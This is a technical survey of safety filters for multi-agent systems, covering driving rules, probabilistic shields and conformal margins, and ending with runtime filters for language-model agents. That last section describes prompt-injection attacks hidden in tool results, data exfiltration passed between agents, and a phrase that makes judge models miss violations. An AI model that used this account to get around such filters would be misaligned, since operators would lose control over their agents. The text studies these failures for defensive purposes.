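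A car can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and then apply the strictest limit on its acceleration. The limits are compatible on a single-lane road because a car never has to speed up for the one behind. With Hasuo's values, a car between two others may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the car ahead, but must not exceed 8 m/s² because of the car behind, so any braking rate between 4 and 8 m/s² satisfies both limits. If the rules also required cars to speed up when someone approached from behind, a car could have to brake and accelerate at once, and its response would have to be calculated for all the vehicles together.

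On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The proper response then depends on which distance became unsafe last. For example, a car that drifts towards another alongside it must stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that any number of cars on such a road will avoid collisions, an outcome they call "utopia", if all of them respond properly at all times.

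Junctions and roundabouts need further definitions, because responses based on two different routes can contradict each other. The rules there depend on which road has priority. A car on the side road may still pull out if the car on the main road has enough time to stop.

RSS also covers some cases in which another driver breaks the rules. If the proper response would not prevent a collision, the car predicts that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the same rate, and looks for an evasive manoeuvre. This manoeuvre must still obey the basic rules towards everyone else, so that it doesn't cause another accident.

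The rules don't depend on how a car chooses its actions, so engineers can use them to filter a learned policy. If every car follows the rules on roads where the proof applies, such a filter passes all three tests: the formulas stay the same, the proof covers any number of cars, and each car checks only nearby cars.

However, computing the policy elsewhere can increase the required distance. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider cars that send part of their computation to a remote server, which lengthens the response time. In the example above, increasing the response time from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds would raise the required gap from 34 to 50 metres. Their software uses the server only while the gap is large enough for the delay. The car prepares to take over the computation if the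 gap becomes too small for the server but is still safe for the car's own computer, including the time needed to switch.

### Objections to responsibility-sensitive safety

The most obvious objection is that other drivers won't always follow the rules exactly, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect them to. Hasuo doesn't expect RSS to eliminate accidents, but argues that it can help determine who is liable for them. In mixed traffic, then, RSS guarantees only that a car won't cause an accident, and the car could still be in one that another driver causes.

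The choice of b_max is also a compromise. If the front car in the example could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap would rise from 34.1 to 39.1 metres. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 59.1 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a car that must never hit the one ahead would have to assume the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world. This would be safe, but it would make traffic worse and annoy other drivers.

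*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines these uncertainties. Intel, whose test fleet used RSS, supported the project. A car can't detect whether the one ahead has new tyres or upgraded brakes, and its own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Friction varies along the road, and a downhill slope lengthens stopping distance. The proof can also fail if a boulder stops the front car abruptly, spilled cargo makes the road slippery, or another car cuts in too close.

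In one calculation, two cars travel at 25 m/s and the response time is half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, where 1 g is about 9.8 m/s², the required distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car's braking has no upper limit, the distance is 727 metres. A single setting therefore can't be both safe on ice and practical on a dry road.

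Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses when the rear car has better brakes than the front one. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² approaches a lorry at 15 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s². If we ignore the response time, each needs 56.25 metres to stop, so the formula requires no gap. But the car gains 18.75 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so with a smaller gap it would hit the lorry while both were still braking. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that b_max is greater than b_min. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation to cover it.

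One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small categories, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and prove safety separately for each. The car then has to work out which category it is in. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) raises a similar problem. It proves that every controller within its RSS limits avoids collisions in a mathematical model, but there must still be a way to detect when the real road no longer matches that model.

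### The standard on other road users

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should determine reasonable values for the parameters. The industry standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) partly does this by listing, for a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. These assumptions cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, not everything physically possible.

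The standard is still active, and an amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions.

IEEE's working group notes that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, and doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. A developer could therefore assume a well-founded limit on how hard other cars brake, and the car could still crash because a sensor measured the distance incorrectly.

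### Why rational play is a poor assumption

Some verification methods assume that every agent acts rationally, so they examine only Nash equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone. Brorholt and colleagues object that learned agents don't always act optimally. The robots that stopped pursuing their targets when the collision penalty rose may be an example.

Even perfectly rational agents may be unsafe. In the corridor, the reward for reaching an end outweighs the penalty for a collision, so a rational robot would accept a collision if it had no other way to get there. Rational agents may also collide when there are several equilibria. If two robots meet at a narrow door, either could reasonably go first, but they collide if each expects the other to wait. To check the assumption, engineers would need to know every agent's reward and show that no other policy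 would earn that agent more, which is rarely possible for a large neural network.

### Online shielding with a probability model

A filter can instead use estimates of how often other agents take each action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, give the example of a service robot that inspects machines in a factory while transporters carry parts through the same narrow corridors. Unlike an ordinary shield, an online shield calculates risks during operation, and only for situations that could arise soon.

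The robot chooses a route only at corners and crossings, so the computer can use the time it spends in a corridor to prepare for the next decision:

1. It works out where the transporters could be when the robot reaches the next crossing, and how likely each arrangement is.
2. For each route the robot could then take, it calculates the probability of a collision within a fixed number of further steps, assuming that the robot makes the safest choices afterwards.
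3. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the routes that are too risky.

The probabilities come from a behaviour model for each transporter. For instance, a transporter might go straight 70 percent of the time at one crossing and turn left otherwise. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest getting these models from expert knowledge or observation, perhaps in a smaller environment.

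The calculation has a finite horizon because almost any risk becomes large if it recurs often enough. A 1 percent risk of collision at each crossing gives a 63 percent chance of at least one collision over 100 crossings. Errors in the behaviour model also accumulate over time. But a short horizon has the same weakness as the limited lookahead of dynamic shields, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between one decision point and the next.

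The usual risk threshold is relative. The shield allows a route if

δ × (risk of the route) ≤ (lowest risk of any route)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three routes have risks of 0.5, 1 and 4 percent, and δ is 0.25. The shield then allows risks of up to 2 percent and blocks only the third route. It never blocks the safest route, so the robot always has a choice. But if the safest route has a 20 percent risk, the same threshold allows risks of up to 80 percent. Designers can set an absolute limit instead, as in Pranger and Könighofer's software.

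Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole journey. If the shield allows a 1 percent risk at each of 20 decisions, the total can reach about 18 percent. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can always keep the total below a chosen limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which actions have random outcomes.)

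A simple example illustrates their argument. Suppose chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability, each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 50 percent. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the robot is on the left, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it allows the unsafe policy, and if it blocks either one, it changes a safe policy. Heck and colleagues therefore also built shields that guarantee the limit but block some safe policies.

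### Recomputing the filter for each decision

Online shielding slows down as more agents come within reach, because the calculation must include the position and planned route of each. If every transporter passes two crossings within the horizon and has three exits at each, it can take nine routes. Three transporters then have 729 combinations of routes, and ten have about 3.5 billion. The calculation can leave out transporters too far away to reach the robot in time, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of transporters nearby.

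RSS avoids this growth by checking the worst case for one neighbour at a time. The chance of hitting at least one of several transporters and the robot's safest next move both depend on all the transporters.

Unlike a fixed filter, an online shield builds a new model for each decision, so it can adapt to a new floor plan or an extra transporter as long as someone supplies a behaviour model. However, it needs too much computation in crowded places, and Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on its computing time. They recommend it only where an agent can safely wait for the result.

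The experiments used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, so they provide little evidence about large groups. Shields improved performance during learning. But in most of the 2022 experiments, policies trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than policies that had never had one. A nearby agent that trained with a filter may therefore be dangerous if its filter is switched off.

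The behaviour model is also hard to check when neural networks control the transporters. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a transporter makes a certain turn less than once in 1,000 visits, engineers would need to watch about 3,000 independent visits without seeing that turn. The model assigns one set of probabilities to each crossing, although a learned transporter may act differently when the service robot is nearby. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative or hostile agents may need more detailed models. Retraining a transporter can change its probabilities, so engineers would have to observe it again, whereas a proof based on a shared filter would still hold.

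## What happens when learned policies break the assumptions?

A safety proof covers only the behaviour that its model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by solving a game in which any departure from the model takes the agent to a "paradise state", where it has already won. If a departure counted as a loss, the environment could win at any moment by breaking the model, and no shield would exist. But the agent can never leave the paradise state, so a shield built exactly as described stops blocking actions after the first departure from the model.

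The platoon's shield, by contrast, keeps no record of the past, so after a departure it continues to run with a table that no longer fits the cars.

Suppose the leader's brakes could deliver 4 m/s², but its old policy never used more than 2. Engineers who modelled the car from recorded drives would have put 2 into the model. Then someone retrains the policy, and it starts to brake at 4, while the follower can still brake at only 2. Both cars are driving at 10 m/s when the leader brakes. The leader reaches the reversing limit of −10 m/s after five seconds and continues at that speed. A follower that brakes at once needs ten seconds to reach the same speed. By then it has driven 25 metres forward and 25 back, while the leader is 50 metres behind its starting point, so the gap has shrunk by 50 metres. If the follower coasts for a second first, it moves 10 metres further forward and the leader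 reverses another 10, so the gap shrinks by 70 metres.

| Follower's first move | Gap the old shield requires | Gap needed if the leader brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | any positive gap | more than 50 m |
| Coast | more than 20 m | more than 70 m |
| Accelerate | more than 42 m | more than 92 m |

These distances are large partly because cars in this model can reverse. If they couldn't, the follower would need 12.5 metres when braking at once and 22.5 metres when coasting first, compared with 10 metres for coasting under the old assumption.

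At a gap of 60 metres, the follower could still avoid a crash by braking immediately, but the old table lets it coast. A second later, the gap is 58 metres and the leader has slowed to 6 m/s. The old table requires only 36 metres in this state, so it lets the follower coast again. The follower actually needs 68 metres by now, and if the leader keeps braking, a crash is unavoidable. The danger arises because the follower can't brake as hard as the leader. If it could also brake at 4 m/s², coasting would again be safe above 20 metres.

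### How a correct model becomes wrong

Some changes in a policy's behaviour don't invalidate a shield. Brorholt and colleagues compute their shields from a model that records which moves are possible but not how likely they are. Such a shield therefore stays valid if a retrained leader brakes ten times as often as before, as long as it never brakes harder. An online shield relies on probabilities, so the change in frequency alone makes its calculated risks wrong.

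Adding agents can also make a filter's behaviour model wrong, even if every network and filter stays the same. A policy that never braked hard in a fleet of ten may do so in a fleet of forty, because it now meets crowded situations that the recordings don't contain.

The filter can change how others behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Engineers record how pedestrians walk near a slow car and use the recordings to decide how much room the car must leave. The car then drives differently, so pedestrians change when they cross, and the recordings no longer describe them. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning that the system causes the shift in its own data.

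Agents that share a network also change together. Suppose each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing a move that the model excludes. If ten robots run separately trained networks, there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one of them acquires such a move, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one network, the chance falls to 1 percent, but all ten acquire the move at once, and no robot has neighbours that still follow the model and can make room for it. Operators can update a few robots first and watch them, but those robots may behave differently once their neighbours are updated too.

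### The cost of wider margins

Engineers could compute the platoon's shield for a leader that brakes at 4 m/s² from the start. To hold its speed at 10 m/s, a car then needs a gap of more than 70 metres instead of 20. In a platoon of ten cars, the nine gaps total at least 630 metres instead of at least 180. At 20 m/s, the required gap rises from 30 metres to 142.5, which leaves little room below the platoon's upper limit of 200.

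This margin still depends on a number that the next update could exceed, so a margin based on the hardware's limits is safer. The leader can't reverse faster than 10 m/s, so a follower at 10 m/s that coasts for a second would need only 120 metres, even if the leader could switch to full reverse instantly. That gap remains sufficient after any retraining, but it is six times the original.

In mixed traffic, wide gaps may not stay open either. The filtered vehicles that Xu and colleagues tested at a roundabout entered gaps that human drivers leave to others, and a learned neighbour could likewise enter the gap that a cautious car leaves. The wider margin would then change the behaviour it was meant to guard against.

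### Can a monitor give a warning in time?

A simpler option is to keep the original thresholds and switch to a fallback action when an agent breaks an assumption. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues already has what is needed to detect this, since it tracks whether the environment still conforms to the model. When the environment stops conforming, the shield enters a "paradise state" and lets every action pass. Engineers could use entry into that state as an alarm instead.

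In the platoon, the alarm often comes too late. The cars decide once a second, so a coasting follower detects the hard braking after one second. If it then brakes for as long as it can, it avoids a crash only if the initial gap was more than 70 metres, but the old shield lets it coast at any gap above 20 metres. Faster sensors that detect the braking after a tenth of a second reduce the required gap only to 52 metres, and instant detection reduces it only to 50.

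The alarm would be in time if the follower had stronger brakes in reserve. If it could switch to 4 m/s² after that first second, it would avoid a crash from any gap at which it could coast under the old table. But it would then brake harder than the car behind it expects, and that car would itself need up to 70 metres. Every car in the platoon would need the same reserve and would have to detect just as quickly that the car ahead was braking.

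Monitors are more useful when the first violation does no harm. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s² while the follower is 150 metres away, the follower can switch to a more cautious, precomputed table. An operator can also catch a change to a robot's network before any unusual action occurs. Each robot could broadcast its network's version number, and its neighbours could use the cautious table until engineers have tested that version. This works only if each robot broadcasts its true version number, so it suits an operator's own fleet better than a public road.

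Changes in frequency take longer to detect. Suppose a model gives a transporter a 1 percent chance of turning left at a crossing, and retraining raises this to 5 percent. A standard sequential test adds up the evidence after every visit and raises an alarm when the data are 100 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one. On average, this takes more than 110 visits, during which the transporter makes at least five of the turns that the filter treated as rare. Detection would be harder in practice, because this test assumes that the engineers guessed the new rate in advance.

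### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Filters that use probabilities can at least account for limited data. If a transporter has never turned left in 300 visits, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a left turn runs from zero to about 1.2 percent. The filter can require an action to be safe enough for every value in that interval, whereas a filter that used the observed frequency of zero would treat the turn as impossible.

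In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) apply this idea to a single agent whose neural network sometimes misreads its surroundings. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the true state directly.) They use labelled examples to estimate how often the network gives each reading in each true state, and put an interval around each estimate. The shield then tracks a range of beliefs about the true state. It allows an action only if the action's probability of being safe is at least a threshold β under every belief in that range.

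In one worked example, the agent is in one of two states, and the probability of the first is between 40 and 60 percent. After a reading that favours the first state, the range becomes 54 to 87 percent. An action that is safe only in the first state passes a threshold of 50 percent but fails one of 60, because it is judged by the low end of the range. It would pass both if it were judged by the middle.

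The experiments compared this shield with one that used single probabilities. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway's centre line using a camera. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid that has 50 states but only three possible readings. A run failed if the agent reached an unsafe state, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. Each row below covers 200 runs at the threshold that gave that shield the fewest failures. The experimenters chose error rates from the intervals either at random or to cause as many failures as possible. The last column is calculated from the other two.

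| Task and error rates | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, random | Single probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet, random | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| TaxiNet, worst case | Single probabilities | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| TaxiNet, worst case | Intervals | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Obstacle, random | Single probabilities | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle, random | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |
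| Obstacle, worst case | Single probabilities | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Obstacle, worst case | Intervals | 8% | 78% | 14% |

Intervals reduced failures in every case, but the robot in Obstacle finished less than half as many runs.

As with online shielding, small risks add up over long runs. With a β of 95 percent, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36 percent. The method was also too slow for the largest task, which had 344 states, so a joint version for a team would soon become impractical.

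Scarbro and Mangal's intervals remain valid when the agent's own policy changes. A new policy may take the aircraft to other parts of the runway, but it doesn't alter how often the camera network misreads a given position. Intervals for a neighbour's behaviour are different because the neighbour's policy determines the probabilities they describe. If the neighbour is retrained, those probabilities may fall outside intervals that were correct for the old policy. The experiments couldn't show what happens then, because their error rates always came from within the intervals.

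### Shields that learn a new model

If the old model is wrong, software can learn a new one while the agents operate. The method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts without any model. It records what happens after each sequence of actions, merges histories that seem to lead to the same results into an automaton, and regularly computes a new shield from that automaton. The shield can block an action the agent has never tried if the situation resembles one that ended badly.

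The software allows actions it has no evidence about, because otherwise the agent could never explore. Waga and colleagues report significantly fewer undesired events during training, but this rule can't guarantee that the first one is prevented. In the platoon, a follower might have to crash before its shield accounted for the leader's new brakes.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious shield that starts with a small set of states engineers already consider safe. A program estimates from data how likely the agent is to remain safe for a fixed number of steps, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and adds states whose result is high enough. The estimate relies on known features, which are measurable quantities from which the program can calculate the probability of each outcome.

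The theorem by Hashimoto and colleagues covers a set chosen before looking at the data. In practice, the program uses the same data to search for a set and repeatedly update it. If it tries 20 unsafe sets, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call the online version a practical template that needs a separate check before the guarantee applies.

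A shield can adapt more reliably when the change affects what the agent can do. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compute a compact description of infinitely many winning strategies instead of a single one. If a motor failure makes an action unavailable, the shield can often continue with another strategy from the same description. It can also take on new goals during operation. The method needs a graph of all possible moves but not their probabilities. Like the platoon's shield, it therefore still works if a neighbour makes familiar moves more often, but a move missing from the graph would invalidate the shield.

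All of these shields fail the strict reuse test when they adapt, because their tables or rules change. An operator who has time to recompute them may accept this, but when a fleet is growing, the data a shield learns from always comes from a smaller fleet than the one it has to protect.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a safety margin, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 pedestrians and measured how far each one strayed from the predicted path. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1 metre. The next pedestrian has at least a 90 percent chance of staying within 1 metre of the predicted path, so a filter can keep the car 1 metre further from that path.

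The calculation requires the new pedestrian to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. If the car now drives closer to pedestrians and they react, this condition fails. Adaptive versions keep adjusting the margin, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that these may guarantee only an average over time, which permits a cluster of failures right after an update.

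Their own method limits how much each update can change. It starts with a margin that is known to be safe, such as 2 metres, and records how others behave. Before it reduces the margin, it adds an allowance for how strongly they might react to the new plan. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend this to teams of robots. For a single type of robot, their rule is:

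new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

where q is the margin that the latest data support and κ is an upper limit on how much the errors can grow per unit of change. With an old margin of 2 metres, a q of 1 metre and a κ of 0.3, the new margin can be 1.23 metres. The robots then collect new data and repeat the calculation.

The rule also shows when widening the margin is useless. Suppose the data require a margin of 2.5 metres and the old margin is 2 metres. If κ is 0.3, a margin of about 2.71 metres is enough. If κ is 1 or more, no margin satisfies the rule, because each extra metre of margin could add at least a metre of error. The method then returns to the initial margin.

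Cherenson and Panagou tested the method on six simulated drones, three light and three heavy, that carried a load together. Each type had a margin for the difference between the force a drone commanded and the force it produced. The drones exchanged messages to divide the load, and the margins affected this division, so changing a margin also changed the force differences. The goal was 95 percent confidence, for each type, that all three drones would stay within their margin in at least 90 percent of missions. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.159 for light drones and 1.481 for heavy ones. All three light drones stayed within their margin in 99.93 percent of missions, and all three heavy drones in 96.11 percent.

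The guarantee therefore held despite a change that the filter itself had caused. But Cherenson and Panagou needed a detailed model of the drones to calculate κ, which was about 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues likewise assume that a small change in the car's plan causes only a proportionally small change in what others do. A learned driver may switch between yielding and going after a tiny change in the car's plan, and no finite κ bounds such a jump.

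Binny's method also recalibrates repeatedly, and its analysis gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, it raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent compared with other conformal methods. But conformal filters can be very restrictive. Scarbro and Mangal compared one with their interval shield in TaxiNet, using a different set of camera errors. With each method at its safest setting, the conformal filter reduced failures from 32 to 12.5 percent but left the aircraft stuck in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 46 percent for the interval shield.

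These tests don't show what happens as a team grows. The load experiment used the same six drones throughout, and in a larger study, Cherenson and Panagou divided 24 robots into four independent teams of six. A margin chosen for a small team can fail in a large one even if no robot changes its behaviour, because each added robot is one more that might exceed its margin.

Designers can permit some exceptions, but this weakens the protection of each robot. If four out of five robots must stay within their margin in 90 percent of missions, a randomly chosen robot is guaranteed only a 72 percent chance of doing so. A larger team can also raise κ if each robot reacts to more neighbours. Engineers would then have to recalculate κ and find a new initial margin, because they had established the old one only for the smaller team.

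## Do fixed filters work for large numbers of language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, run a command or transfer money. Filters for robots use equations of motion to determine what can follow each action. Tool calls have no such compact model, because an email can contain any text and its consequences depend on who reads it. Filters for these agents therefore check each proposed call against written rules about the call, the data it carries and what happened before it.

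Such a filter usually doesn't have to look ahead. Refusing a call changes nothing in the outside world, so if the agent has broken no rule so far, a refusal won't break one. Refusing is like standing still for a robot that can stop instantly. But refusing can sometimes do harm. For instance, if an agent has shut down a server for maintenance, the filter must let it start the server again.

### One rule, step by step

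Several systems use short rules of this kind. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, describe two of them. A rule in AgentSpec consists of a trigger, a condition and a response, while Progent's rules restrict which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example with the same three parts, for agents that write software. In simplified form it is:

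- trigger: the agent is about to upload a file
- condition: the file's label is "public"
- response: allow the upload if the condition holds, otherwise block it

Suppose an agent may read a company's confidential inventory but must not send it to an outside website. It first uploads a harmless status report, which the rule allows. It then copies the inventory into the report, and the filter changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats the upload command, the filter blocks it. A filter without a record of past actions could not allow the first command and block the second, because they are identical.

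A command's text often doesn't show everything the command will do. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records what it does. The changes take effect only if the rules allow all of them. Sistla and colleagues tested one set of rules on two collections of programming tasks, changing only the initial labels. Tether blocked every attack it could trace, but it also blocked 2.3 percent of harmless runs in one collection and 5 percent in the other. These figures exclude attacks through services that Tether can't trace in detail and attacks that are harmful only because of what a text means.

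An operator can attach the same rule to any number of agents, and each check takes the same amount of computation. But the rule limits only each agent's individual actions. Suppose one agent copies the inventory into a folder that a second agent also uses. If each agent's filter keeps its own labels, the second filter still treats the copy as public and allows the upload. To prevent this, the filters have to share their labels.

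### A budget for the whole fleet

A fixed spending limit for each agent has the same problem. Suppose a company has a budget of $4,000 and a filter that stops each agent from spending more than $100. With 40 agents, the total can't exceed $4,000. With 41, it can reach $4,100, even though every filter works as designed. An agent that can start other agents can also spend another $100 through each one.

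The operator could lower each agent's limit whenever another agent joins, but with 400 agents each could spend only $10, even if most of them never buy anything. A shared ledger avoids this. Before each payment, the filter checks the total already spent and refuses the payment if it would bring that total above $4,000. Like a cap on the share of robots in a loading bay, this limits the total without setting a separate limit for each agent.

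The ledger must process requests one at a time, checking and recording each payment in a single step. Suppose the agents have spent $3,950 and two of them each request $40. If both filters read the total before either records a payment, both calculate $3,990 and approve, and the total reaches $4,030. If the ledger processes the requests in turn, the first succeeds and the second fails.

With this ordering, the limit holds for any number of agents, and each request takes about the same amount of work. But every payment depends on one shared ledger, which receives more requests as the fleet grows. If the ledger is unreachable, the filter has to refuse all payments. The operator can reduce the traffic by letting agents reserve $10 at a time and spend it without asking again. But the ledger must count reserved money as spent, so 400 agents with one reservation each would use up the budget before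 any of them had paid for anything.

A ledger alone would also let one agent spend the full $4,000. Keeping the $100 limit as a second rule prevents this.

### Which rules can a filter enforce exactly?

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which rules a filter can enforce without missing a violation or blocking an action in a history that obeys the rule. Every violation of such a rule must happen at a definite moment, so that the filter can block the action that would cause it. The filter must also be able to recognise that action from its stored record and facts it can look up reliably.

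Spending limits and the rule "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" meet both requirements. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later. An engineer could replace it with a stricter rule that allows no new payment until the agent has confirmed the last one.

Ray's theorem covers a single ordered sequence of actions. A shared ledger records all agents' payments in such a sequence, so the theorem should also apply to a fleet's budget. The table extends the same reasoning to other rules.

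| Rule | What the filter needs | Exact? | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment above $100 | The proposed payment | Yes | None |
| No agent spends more than $100 in total | That agent's record | Yes | The fleet's possible total rises |
| All agents together spend at most $4,000 | A shared ledger | Yes | The ledger receives more requests |
| No agent sends anything after the user withdraws permission | A shared record of permission | Yes | More filters must consult that record |
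| No personal data goes to unapproved recipients | A judgement about the text | No | Missed violations add up |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | Knowledge of the future | No | None, because no filter can enforce it |

Engineers may also want to check in advance whether a set of rules can ever block anything. Ray proved that no algorithm can always answer this if the rules use two counters that can fall as well as rise. The question is decidable for a class of rules whose counters only rise, which includes simple spending limits. A budget that adds refunds back falls outside that class, though a filter can still enforce it.

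The rule about personal data meets the first requirement, but no lookup can reliably determine whether a text contains personal data. The filter therefore has to use a judge, usually another language model, which sometimes misses violations or blocks harmless actions.

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, of which 35 described attacks. A statistical method set each judge's threshold to keep the share of missed violations below a target. With a target of 10 percent, one of the better judges missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. With a target of 5 percent, every judge's threshold blocked all instructions, because the sample was too small. Each threshold came from half the attacks, and with 17 or 18 examples the standard version of this method can't certify a rate below about 5.3 percent, even if the judge catches every attack.

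Certifying a filter is much harder for a fleet of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each propose one violation, and the operator wants at most a 5 percent chance that any of them gets through. Ray's method for a single agent divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. Dividing it by 1,000 violations instead leaves 0.005 percent for each, and certifying that rate takes at least 19,999 examples of violations. The examples must also resemble the violations that the agents will propose later, which is unlikely if an attacker adapts. When Ray added a short phrase to the text given to the judges, 8 of 11 judges missed between 20 and 60 percentage points more violations. If the same judge checks every agent, a phrase that makes it miss one agent's violation may make it miss the others' too.

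Blocking also changes what an agent does next. In 949 test runs per setting, a filter with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of all calls, and task completion fell from 25 to 18 percent. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 only with it. A judge's error rate on recorded actions therefore can't predict how safe the agents will be with the filter on.

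### Following information from agent to agent

Several agents can together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. Suppose agent A summarises a document from an unknown sender and passes the summary to agent B. Agent B adds figures from a confidential file and asks agent C to email the result to an outside address. C has opened neither the document nor the file, so a filter that checks only C's tool calls would allow the email.

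Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a filter called FORGE for such cases. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and links each point to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Engineers write the rules in Datalog, a language in which a program derives new facts from known ones. In words, a rule against the email above is:

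- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event is secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on a secret event.
- Block any action that sends data outside and is both tainted and secret.

The first two lines are recursive, so FORGE can follow a chain of any length. It traces C's email back through B to both the document and the file, and blocks the email. The rules don't include the number of agents, so they stay the same when agents join. The guarantee also holds for any number of agents, as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence.

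The largest team of cooperating agents in these tests had five members. They looked for evidence linking drugs to health problems, and had to get a supervisor's approval before requesting data from drug labels. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests. FORGE blocked all such requests, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with and without the filter. The filter increased the average trial's duration from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

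A separate speed test ran up to 32 customer-service agents at once. With 32 agents, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's software. When Palumbo and colleagues replayed recorded requests, the server made about 24,000 decisions per second. That would be enough for 1,200 agents making 20 requests per second each, so the number of requests may not be the main difficulty.

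The history behind each request could be a bigger problem. The replay used a graph of fixed size, but a real graph grows as agents work, and each new message from a language model links to every message the model received. If every message depended on all the earlier ones, the graph would have 4,950 links after 100 messages and about 500,000 after 1,000. If agents influence one another, a larger fleet also adds to the history of each action. FORGE passes the reuse and guarantee tests under its assumptions, but nobody has shown that the computation it needs per agent stays bounded in a large, connected team. Palumbo and colleagues suggest updating earlier results instead of recomputing them, which would help with long tasks.

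Agents may also have less freedom as their team grows. FORGE can't determine whether a message influenced an agent, so it treats every message as if it did. If each tainted agent messages a different untainted agent every round, an untrusted document that first taints one agent will have tainted 1,024 after ten rounds. Any of them that has also handled a secret can no longer send anything outside.

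The choice of rules makes a large difference. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The stricter rules block important actions whenever the agent has read untrusted content. The finer rules check whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from. Every setting in the table also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

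| Filter | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Only tools chosen in advance for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, stricter rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, finer rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The finer rules let agents complete nearly twice as many tasks, with almost the same protection. But they still blocked about a quarter of the tasks that agents could complete without a filter. These tests used single agents, so they don't show how much larger that share would be for a large team.

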